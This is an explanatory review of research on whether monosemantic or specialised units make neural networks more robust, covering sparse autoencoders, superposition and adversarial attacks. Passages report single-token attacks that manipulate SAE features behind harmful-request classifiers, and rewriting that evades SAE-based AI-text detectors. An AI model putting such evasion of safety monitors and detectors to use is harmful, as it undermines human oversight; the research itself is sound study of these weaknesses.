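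Spreading a concept over many units does not always make a network more robust. *The Structure of Evolved Representations Across Different Substrates for Artificial Intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) compared recurrent neural networks with Markov Brains, which are evolved networks of small logic gates. The Markov Brains stored information about their surroundings in a few nodes, while the neural networks spread it across all their nodes and were more vulnerable to sensor noise.

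The networks differ in completeness, the degree to which a single unit encodes a concept, and those with higher completeness were more robust. If every node encodes a little of every concept, noise in any sensor can affect all the concepts at once. But logic gates and artificial neurons also process noise differently, so the spread of information may not be why their robustness differs.

The table separates experiments that varied a setting within one kind of model from those that only compared different models.

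| Family | Sense of "specialised" | Disturbance | Effect on robustness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding and ordinary layers | Responds to few images | Worst-case perturbation | Higher with sparse coding in all but one comparison | Compared models |
| Sparse coding with a stronger activity penalty | Responds to few images | Worst-case perturbation | Guarantees can cover larger attacks, but accuracy is lower | Varied specialisation |
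| Boltzmann machines with and without sparse weights | Input-sparse | New seeds and shuffled data | No clear effect | Varied specialisation |
| Boltzmann machines, PCA, ICA and autoencoders | Input-sparse | New seeds and shuffled data | Higher in models with noisy codes | Compared models |
| Associative memories with higher powers | Class-selective | Attacks built on low-power networks | Higher | Varied specialisation, along with how units combine |
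| Associative memories with higher powers | Class-selective | Attacks built on the same network | All networks fail, and the change required seems larger at high powers | Varied specialisation, along with how units combine |
| Contractive autoencoders | None: the penalty targets sensitivity | Tiny changes to the input | Higher by design, with worse reconstruction | Worked example |
| Variational autoencoders with a total-correlation penalty | One factor per unit | Worst-case perturbation | Higher, but not generally because of disentanglement | Varied the penalty, with no noticeable gain in specialisation |
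| Evolved networks and neural networks | Each concept stored in few nodes | Sensor noise | Higher | Compared models |

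## Are single-concept units more robust than units that mix concepts?

"Specialised" here means monosemantic: each unit represents a single concept. Image codes built from such units have been more robust than ordinary codes to wrong labels, noisy images and small training sets, and about as accurate on clean data. This is strong evidence against the claimed trade-off, but it doesn't cover every disturbance. In language models, changing one word can change many of the active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and many narrow SAE features do not reappear after retraining.

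### Two ways to make units monosemantic

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared an ordinary code for photographs with two monosemantic ones. The ordinary code came from contrastive learning, which minimises

loss = −log [ e^(a·b) / (e^(a·b) + average of e^(a·c)) ]

Here a and b are the codes of two altered versions of one photograph, and each c is the code of a different photograph. The product a·b multiplies the two codes unit by unit and adds up the results. The loss is low when a·b is large and the products with the codes of other photographs are small.

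Non-negative contrastive learning uses the same loss but sets every negative number in the code to zero, which separates concepts. Suppose a spaniel has the code (1, 0) and a car has (0, 1), so their product is 0. Rotating both codes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their product is still 0, so the ordinary loss is the same, but each unit now responds to both spaniels and cars. The non-negative version rules out the rotated codes because one contains a negative number. Without negative numbers, two codes have a product of 0 only if no unit is active in both, so unrelated photographs have to use different units.

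The other monosemantic code came from a top-k sparse autoencoder, which leaves the trained encoder as it is and rewrites its output in three steps:

1. Subtract a learned offset from the ordinary code and compute each feature's response as a weighted sum of the result.
2. Keep the k largest responses and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the ordinary code by adding up the learned patterns of the active features, each multiplied by its response.

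Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt code. Zhang and colleagues used 2,048 features, of which 256 were active for each photograph.

### Wrong labels, noisy images and few examples

The encoders were ResNet-18 networks trained without labels on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers then froze each encoder, replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's code. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

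| Images | Wrong training labels | Ordinary code | Non-negative code | SAE code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.9% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7% | 44.9% | 39.1% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label can still be the most common one. With 100 classes, 10% of the spaniels keep the label "spaniel", while each of the 99 wrong labels appears on only about 0.9% of them. The classifier has to learn this pattern without memorising the errors. On ImageNet-100, the ordinary code kept 51% of its clean accuracy, compared with 72% for the non-negative code and 69% for the SAE code.

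Differences of a point or so may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, for example, the non-negative code's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 53.9% when 10% of the labels were wrong. The gaps with 90% of the labels wrong are too large to be due to chance.

Wrong labels disturb the classifier's training but leave the input to the units unchanged. To test input noise, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on clean ImageNet-100 photographs and added random noise to the test photographs. They also tested the classifiers on sketches and artificially stylised pictures of the same classes. Classifiers using either monosemantic code were more accurate than those using the ordinary code, and their lead grew with the strength of the noise.

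These results seem to conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos, whose less class-selective networks did better on corrupted images. Units in the non-negative code are class-selective as well as monosemantic, since each is active almost only for one class. But Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network during supervised training, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the final code. The harm to corruption robustness may come from selectivity in early layers.

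Monosemantic units also helped when there were few labelled examples. In this test, the researchers trained the whole network further, with or without the non-negative rule. With 10% of the ImageNet-100 training set, the non-negative network was less accurate on the training photographs but 3.9 percentage points more accurate on new ones, so it had memorised less. When the labels were noisy, its lead on new photographs reached 11.9 points.

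A test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 language model, gave a mixed result. Further training on a new task can weaken a model's safety training, so the researchers compared an ordinary add-on to the model's weights with one restricted to sparse, non-negative responses. They scored the model's answers for unsafe content, with lower scores being safer. The score rose from 4.83 to 7.90 after training on a sentiment task with the ordinary add-on, but fell to 3.53 with the sparse one. After training on general instructions, the scores were almost equal, at 6.12 with the ordinary add-on and 6.04 with the sparse one. The researchers measured how sparse the add-on's responses were, but not whether each represented a single concept.

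The same doubt applies to the image results, because both methods make the code sparse as well as monosemantic. A top-k step discards seven-eighths of the features, which could remove noise even if each remaining feature mixed several concepts. Sparsifying front ends, which keep only an image's largest coefficients, protected classifiers similarly. Comparing these methods with a sparse code whose features are deliberately mixed would show how much monosemanticity adds to robustness.

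In the classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, the most accurate class was "boathouse", and the photographs that most strongly activated the unit with the largest weight for that class all showed boathouses. The corresponding unit for "jeans", the least accurate class, responded to a mixture of classes. Across all classes, the most active unit was more monosemantic for correctly classified photographs than for misclassified ones. However, a typical photograph of a boathouse may be easy to classify and also activate a consistent unit, without one causing the other.

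None of these experiments used worst-case perturbations. They show that monosemantic codes withstand noise and overfitting, which don't target the model.

### Why might mixing concepts make a unit fragile?

Zhang and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 40 concepts and a code of 20 units. In the monosemantic version, each unit represented one concept and the other 20 concepts had no unit. In the polysemantic version, the units shared more than 20 concepts. The task was to name the strongest concept in each example. The polysemantic code was more accurate on clean data, but the monosemantic code was more accurate when 90% of the training labels were wrong or the test inputs were noisy.

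Their theorem covers a smaller case with two concepts and one unit. The strengths of the concepts, x₁ and x₂, are each zero with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label shows whether x₁ is larger than x₂. A monosemantic unit outputs x₁, and a polysemantic unit outputs x₁ − x₂. The theorem measures how well a unit separates the two classes by

J = (difference between the class means) / (σ₀σ₁)

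where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the unit's response within each class. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for the monosemantic unit and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. Wrong labels reduce both, but the polysemantic unit's score falls faster. Once a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic unit scores at least as high.

This crossover depends on the scale of the units. Doubling a unit's response doubles the difference between the means but quadruples σ₀σ₁, so J halves even though the unit carries the same information. Dividing by √(σ₀σ₁) instead removes the effect of scale. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the monosemantic unit's score then falls from 1.59 to 0.65, and the polysemantic unit's from 2.76 to 0.88. The polysemantic unit's score still falls by a larger percentage, 68% against 59%, but it remains higher. This is expected, because the label depends on x₁ − x₂,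 which is exactly what this unit outputs.

In the two-concept case, the specialised unit is less useful but loses a smaller share of its usefulness, which is the opposite of the claimed trade-off.

### What can a change of one word do?

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAE features against worst-case perturbations. They changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in short texts and compared the active features before and after. They chose some changes to make the active features as different as possible from the original ones, and others to make them resemble the features of an unrelated text. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on texts from four datasets.

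Changes of the first kind left only about 20 to 30% of the strongest features in common with the original text. Changes of the second kind nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. The researchers also tried to switch chosen features on or off, and succeeded with more than 60% of them in most settings and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. Switching a feature off was easier than switching it on, which agrees with the guarantees for sparse coding. Several of the features they switched off had clear and consistent meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret on ordinary text can still be fragile.

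The language model's own activations still contained the broad topic of the text. Linear classifiers read those activations to detect, for example, whether a request was harmful, and the share of texts they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the changes. But this comparison favours the classifiers, because the changes targeted the SAE features, not the classifiers. Broad properties of a text can also survive when narrower ones change. Li and colleagues did not run the same attack on single neurons, so we can't conclude that monosemantic units are more fragile than polysemantic ones.

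Some of the fragility may come from the cut-off that makes an SAE sparse. Suppose an SAE keeps the two strongest of three features, whose responses are 5, 3.1 and 3.0. If a small change raises the third response to 3.2, the third feature replaces the second, so half of the active features change even though the responses have barely moved.

A test with synonyms fits this explanation. When one word was replaced with a synonym, a change not aimed at the SAE, the original and edited texts shared between 66% and 73% of their strongest features. None of the individually tracked features switched on or off. Those features had been among the strongest or weakest for the original text, so they were far from the cut-off.

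### Do detectors built on SAE features work on new data?

Many researchers have trained classifiers on SAE features, hoping that single-concept inputs would make them more reliable on unfamiliar data. In the jailbreak experiment by Smith and colleagues, however, classifiers trained on a few SAE features were less reliable than those trained on raw activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on SAE features performed only as well as those trained on raw activations.

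Dugan and colleagues' own results, from October 2026, look more favourable. They built detectors of AI-written text from Gemma-2-2B. One was the model itself, fine-tuned for the task. The others were linear classifiers on SAE features from either the fine-tuned model or the original. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on text like the training data and on three collections that differ from it.

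| Detector | Familiar text | New collection 1 | New collection 2 | New collection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further-trained model | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| SAE features of the further-trained model | 97.5 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| SAE features of the original model | 91.4 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| SAE features of the original model, well-described features only | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |

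The classifier using SAE features of the original model did worse than the further-trained model on familiar text but better on all three new collections. This gain probably comes more from the original model than from the SAE, because the classifier using SAE features of the further-trained model failed on nearly the same collections as that model did. Further training seems to have made the model too specific to its training data. The table lacks results for a linear classifier on the original model's raw activations, which we would need to measure the SAE's contribution.

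The last row is a partial test of monosemanticity. Dugan and colleagues kept only the features whose activity a short description predicted well. Performance fell by 2 points on familiar text and 8 points on the second new collection, though the loss may come from giving the classifier fewer features. When the SAE had been trained further on the task's texts, the same selection made almost no difference on the new collections.

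Some features were very precise. In a collection of peer reviews, one feature responded to double colons after a bold heading. It was active in 54,293 AI-written reviews and only 11 human ones. A detector that relied on this feature would fail as soon as a new model formatted its headings differently, even though the feature itself would be robust and still detect double colons perfectly.

A general request to make AI-written text sound more human changed the detectors' decisions for at most 8.7% of documents, while repeated rewriting aimed at the features behind each decision changed them for 60 to 100%. The comparison covered only detectors built on SAE features, so it doesn't show whether a detector built on raw activations would be more robust.

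### How a precise unit can be unreliable

In SAEs, feature absorption can cause high precision with low recall. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a failure in which other features partly capture a concept that should belong to its main feature.

Suppose an SAE has one feature for dogs and another for spaniels. If both activate on every spaniel, 100 photographs of dogs, 20 of them spaniels, produce 120 activations. If the spaniel feature's pattern also includes everything that dogs have in common, the dog feature can stay inactive on spaniels. The SAE then rebuilds the code just as accurately with only 100 activations, and training favours this because it penalises active features.

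The dog feature's precision is still perfect, but its recall is 80%, and the 20% of dogs it misses are all spaniels. If spaniels make up 60% of the dogs in new data, its recall falls to 40%. A detector that relies on the feature then loses half of its detections, even though no one has altered the photographs. Anyone who checks only the photographs that activate the feature will not notice the problem.

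More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and the ones trained on less data often had less absorption.

SAE features can also have low recall because they are narrower than human concepts. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* matched features with entries in HowNet, a database in which experts define words using a set of basic concepts. Only about 1% of these concepts needed just one feature, and most needed more than six. Adding features mainly increased recall without reducing precision. A detector that uses only one of these features will therefore miss part of the concept from the start.

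### Which units reappear after retraining?

Precision and recall also affect reproducibility differently. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They called a feature pure if at least half of the protein positions that activated it held the same amino acid.

They trained three SAEs with different random seeds and paired each feature in one with its closest counterpart in each of the other two. A feature counts as having reappeared if its average similarity to its two counterparts was at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 743 features in one layer, 50% of the pure ones reappeared, compared with 17% of the rest. More specialised units were therefore more robust to a change of random seed.

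But among the 98 pure features, those that covered more of their amino acid reappeared more reliably (rank correlation 0.58). For each of the 18 amino acids with more than one pure feature, the feature with the highest recall reappeared, while only 29 of the 78 other features did. Narrow features are active less often, which could make them harder to learn, but adjusting for this did not change the correlation.

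Some of the features that failed to reappear detected real biological patterns. Four responded to sites that bind zinc, and another responded to a histidine (an amino acid) within a three-part pattern found in many enzymes. The histidine feature detected 9 of the 23 copies of this pattern in the data. In proteins that contained the pattern, it did not respond to any other histidine. These five features had similarity scores of only 0.21 to 0.41.

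Jedryszek and Crook compared groups of features that were active together to test whether each SAE represents the same pattern with a different combination of features. For the five biological patterns, the groups overlapped by only 0.13 across seeds, compared with 0.36 for ordinary amino-acid features, which counts against that explanation. Five features in one layer of one model are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers also measured recall against all occurrences of the amino acid, so a zinc feature could cover most zinc sites and still have low recall because most cysteines and histidines don't bind zinc.

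In language models, the reproducibility of SAE features depends strongly on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if its input weights and output pattern both closely matched those of a single feature in the 500-million-token SAE.

| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
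|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE with an activity penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| SAE with a fixed average number of active features | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The small-sample SAEs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the large one, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that SAEs will learn the same features. These percentages may be lower with new seeds. In two of the three matched pairs published as examples, the feature had the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random weights.

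Features that don't return might simply be less useful. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which features that changed between seeds contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. If so, their fragility is a defect that brings no gain in usefulness. The zinc features show that a fragile feature can have a real meaning, but Jedryszek and Crook did not test whether Boltz-1 uses them.

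### What does monosemanticity cost?

An SAE with only single-concept features may describe its data less efficiently. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) compares three quantities. Rate is the average number of active features, and distortion is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations. Polysemanticity measures how far each feature's direction is from the nearest concept. It is 0 for a feature that points exactly along one concept and 0.5 for a feature halfway between two unrelated concepts.

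Suppose long ears and a muzzle appear together in 30% of photographs, and each appears alone in another 10%. Every missing or wrongly added concept adds 1 to that photograph's error.

| Features in the SAE | Average error | Average number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One feature for ears and muzzle combined | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Separate features for ears and muzzle | 0 | 0.8 |

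When there is room for only one feature, the feature that combines ears and muzzle has less error than the ears feature and is active less often. Combining helps here because ears appear with a muzzle more often than without one. Two separate features remove the error but require more than twice as many activations as the combined feature.

For any monosemantic SAE in this setting, the error and the number of active features add up to the average number of concepts present, which is 0.8 in the example. With the combined feature, the total is 0.5. Mencattini and colleagues proved more generally that if the best SAE with a given number of active features is polysemantic, a monosemantic SAE has more error with the same number of active features and needs more of them to match the best SAE's error. There is no penalty if the best SAE is monosemantic, which depends on how often concepts occur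 together and how many features the SAE has.

The proof assumes that concepts are at right angles to one another, that each is either fully present or absent, and that every feature is an exact sum of concepts. Real activations may not meet any of these conditions, so the size of the effect in a real language model is unknown.

The same arithmetic shows how the combined feature could be less robust. Suppose that in new data, ears and muzzles appear together in only 10% of photographs, and each appears alone in 20%. The ears feature now has an average error of 0.3, while the combined feature has an error of 0.4. The combined feature was better only because ears and muzzles usually appeared together in the original data. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. One could test it by training SAEs with different amounts of polysemanticity, then changing which concepts occur together.

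*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* measured a related trade-off in trained models in November 2026. It compared neurons with SAE features on fidelity, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that the units can rebuild, and on stability. Units are stable in this sense if they remain distinguishable from one another when several are active. The measure doesn't cover whether they withstand noise or reappear after retraining.

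Stability depends on how much units overlap and how many are active at once. If K units are active, the largest overlap must be less than 1/(2K − 1), which is 1/9 for five units. The stability score is the highest percentile of the measured overlaps and activity levels at which this condition still holds. Neurons had high fidelity, because they are the layer's own coordinates, but low stability. Features from published SAEs were generally more stable but lost some of the original information.

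The paper also tested an SAE design that avoided that loss. Each feature has learned positive and negative thresholds and is inactive between them. On Wikipedia text, this design reconstructed 97% of the variation in Gemma-2-2B's activations and had a stability score of 99.8%. A standard top-k SAE trained on the same text reconstructed 89% and had a stability score of 39%. The new design had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

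Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, more stable features were more monosemantic (rank correlation 0.71). This is consistent with the proof by Mencattini and colleagues, because more active features or better training can improve both an SAE's accuracy and its monosemanticity.

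## Does brittleness come from overlap between features?

A unit might be fragile because it mixes features, not because it is narrow. According to the superposition explanation, networks store features in overlapping directions, so an attacker can activate one feature by slightly changing many others. "Specialised" here means that a feature has a direction to itself, and the disturbances considered are mainly worst-case perturbations. The explanation predicts the reverse of the claimed trade-off, because specialised features should be more robust, while overlap makes a network more useful by letting it store more features.

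In small artificial networks, more overlap between features makes attacks more effective. But an image classifier with much less overlap before its final step was hardly more accurate under attack.

### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose a layer has 20 dimensions and the data contain 100 useful features. The layer could use one dimension for each of the 20 most important features and ignore the rest. It could also store more than 20 by using a direction that combines several dimensions for each feature. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of them have to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Interference is the false activation of one feature by another whose direction overlaps with it.

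Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how well h matches each direction, b contains learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying x by W and then by Wᵀ is the same as multiplying it by WᵀW, a table of the overlaps between every pair of features. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

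When every feature was always present, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. As features became rarer, it stored more, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more crowded arrangements, such as five features in two dimensions. A negative offset can remove the small interference that one active feature causes. Larger errors arise when several overlapping features are active together, but this seldom happens if each is rare, so overlap causes little error on ordinary data.

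Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 dimensions. If all 100 directions have a length of 1, their typical overlap can't be less than about 0.2. So suppose that one feature, the target, overlaps with each of the other 99 by either 0.2 or −0.2:

1. The target is absent, and one feature that overlaps with it by 0.2 is present with a strength of 1. This gives the target a false response of 0.2, which an offset of −0.2 removes.
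2. An attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.01, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.002 to the target's response, but together they add about 0.2.
3. The output now shows the target at a strength of 0.2, although the attacker never touched the target itself.

The whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.1, a tenth of the original input's length. Without overlap, a change of this length could raise the target's response by at most 0.1, and only by altering the target directly. If the 99 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the response by 0.02, so overlap matters much more under attack than under random noise.

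The arithmetic is the same as for a broad unit that adds up many weak inputs. Overlap raises the participation ratio of the target's response from 1, where it depends on a single input, to about 21. A feature can depend on many inputs even if it looks monosemantic on ordinary data, where few features are present at once.

### Does more overlap make a network easier to attack?

Elhage and colleagues let an attacker change each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because overlap can be the best solution even with unlimited data. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks.

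Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them the networks stored and the more damage an attack generally did. But vulnerability fell when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. Making features rarer also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with more overlap look safer, so it can't explain why they were more vulnerable.

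*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Because this rule also gives the true class of an attacked input, the researchers could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class.

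Their network passes the evidence through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To make the network choose class B instead of class A, the best attack changes each input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_B − w_A)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which the bottleneck stores input i, and w_A and w_B are the directions from which the final step reads the two classes. Overlap makes inputs that belong to a third class useful to the attacker, because without it this product is zero for all of them. Projected gradient descent found attacks that matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes.

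When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of the 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table shows how accuracy under attack changed as the researchers added classes.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

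The number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, although having more classes could make a network easier to attack even without overlap. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

Another experiment, by Stevinson and colleagues, compared features within one network by forcing one class to keep a direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks that switched the answer between two of the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. The specialised feature did not help attacks on other features, but this doesn't show how easily an attacker could change the specialised feature itself.

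Overlap may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

### Overlap in image classifiers

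Stevinson and colleagues then inserted bottlenecks into vision transformers, just before the final step. They measured how strongly each successful attack pushed the network towards each class. They compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original class and the one that replaced it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

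The same effect appeared without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes a network use fewer dimensions than it has. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show that overlap shapes the attacks, but not that a network with less overlap is harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, such a network was barely harder to attack. The attacker in the next table could change each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255.

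| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

In networks of the same design, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten. Yet the share of clean accuracy that survived the attack also fell, from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of limited capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low. Reducing overlap in this layer is also not enough to make the network robust. Earlier layers may still contain overlapping features, or the attacks may exploit a different weakness.

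Overlap made no clear difference to the networks' robustness to average-case perturbations. On corrupted images, the networks kept 85–87% of their clean accuracy at every bottleneck size.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. An attacker uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and overlap may be the main weakness only when a network has too few dimensions for its task.

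### Why might adversarial training reduce overlap?

Ordinary training penalises interference only for combinations of features that occur in the data. If two independent features are each present in 10% of examples, both are present in only 1%. An attacker can activate overlapping features together in any example, so overlap increases the loss much more in adversarial training. The network can reduce this loss by moving the features' directions apart or by storing fewer features.

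In the 2022 experiments, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples, with attacks 10% of the input's length, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one matched pair, the ordinary network had about twice the average overlap of the adversarially trained one. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their remaining overlap would predict, so the number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine robustness.

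Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured overlap indirectly. They trained SAEs on ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error. We would expect this if those networks had less superposition. But adversarial training also produces smoother filters and simpler features, which may be easier to reconstruct even if they overlap just as much.

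They also counted how many SAE features were active in the last stage of an ordinary network. A repeated attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as we would expect if it worked by activating many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. An SAE may use extra features to represent any unusual activation, so the count is not direct evidence of interference.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap by making a network drop its non-robust features. The test used the same design of 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong, with an amplitude of 6.0, and 70 weak, with an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

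This answer follows partly from the weak features' low amplitude. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which the strong features mostly determine. By a rough calculation, that made the attack about five to seven times as large as a weak feature at full strength. Ignoring a strong feature also adds 900 times as much squared error as ignoring a weak one, because the error grows with the square of the amplitude, so a network that has to drop some features will drop the weak ones first. The test doesn't show what happens to a feature that is strong but fragile, or weak but highly predictive of a label.

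In another of Elimadi's experiments, all the features had the same amplitude, which avoids this problem. The adversarially trained network again dropped more features than the ordinary one at all four sparsity levels. However, Elimadi chose this range of sparsity because the difference appeared consistently within it.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than those the network kept. This is hard to check because the printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 dimensions with one another. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. Even with WᵀW, a dropped feature's direction may mean very little because its weights are close to zero.

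### When robust training adds features

Adversarial training doesn't always make a network use fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features in a layer by training an SAE on it and measuring how evenly the activity was spread:

effective features = e^H, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is one SAE feature's share of all the activity. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the features have to overlap. In small networks whose true overlaps were known, the measure correlated with the correct values at 0.94.

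How adversarial training affected the number of effective features depended on how difficult the task was for the network. The number rose by up to 100% with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. It also fell in narrow networks and rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

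Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it withstand attacks, while one without spare capacity has to discard some features. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in the same kind of network, since distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is much harder than distinguishing CIFAR-10's ten. But the two studies used different measures, and neither applied both to the same networks.

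The increases are evidence against the idea that a network must reduce superposition to become robust. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because a wide layer may have room for extra features without more overlap. The results are also measured relative to ordinary training, and the number of effective features depends on the SAE's settings.

Bereska and colleagues also found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that each feature then occupies several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, a network can have many polysemantic neurons and little superposition.

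### Do robust language models have simpler circuits?

If adversarial training reduces overlap, it may also make the parts of a network easier to separate. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Several copies of the model trained further on the same text. One trained normally, and the others also trained against attacks on the lists of numbers that represent each token.

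In the main comparison, an attack raised the ordinary model's prediction loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Both models completed sentences such as "After Anna and Ben met, Ben gave the book to" with the right name over 99% of the time. An SAE reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary model's, and 26% fewer SAE features were active at the relevant positions in these sentences.

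Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, meaning the connections inside the model that produce it. Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections by estimated importance, kept only the top ones, and replaced the signals in the rest with signals from a version of the sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections each model needed to recover a given share of its normal performance.

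| Performance recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's advantage appeared only when the circuit had to reproduce the behaviour closely. The difference at 90% and 95% also appeared in other adversarially trained copies and with a second collection of training text. The advantage may arise because many weak connections in the ordinary model each contribute a little to the last part of its performance, as we would expect from interference, but the experiment didn't test this.

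The robust model did worse on another task, in which the models had to complete a range of years with a later year than the one it started with. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model, where the maximum is 1. The two models performed equally well only on the name task, so we don't know whether robust models generally have smaller circuits.

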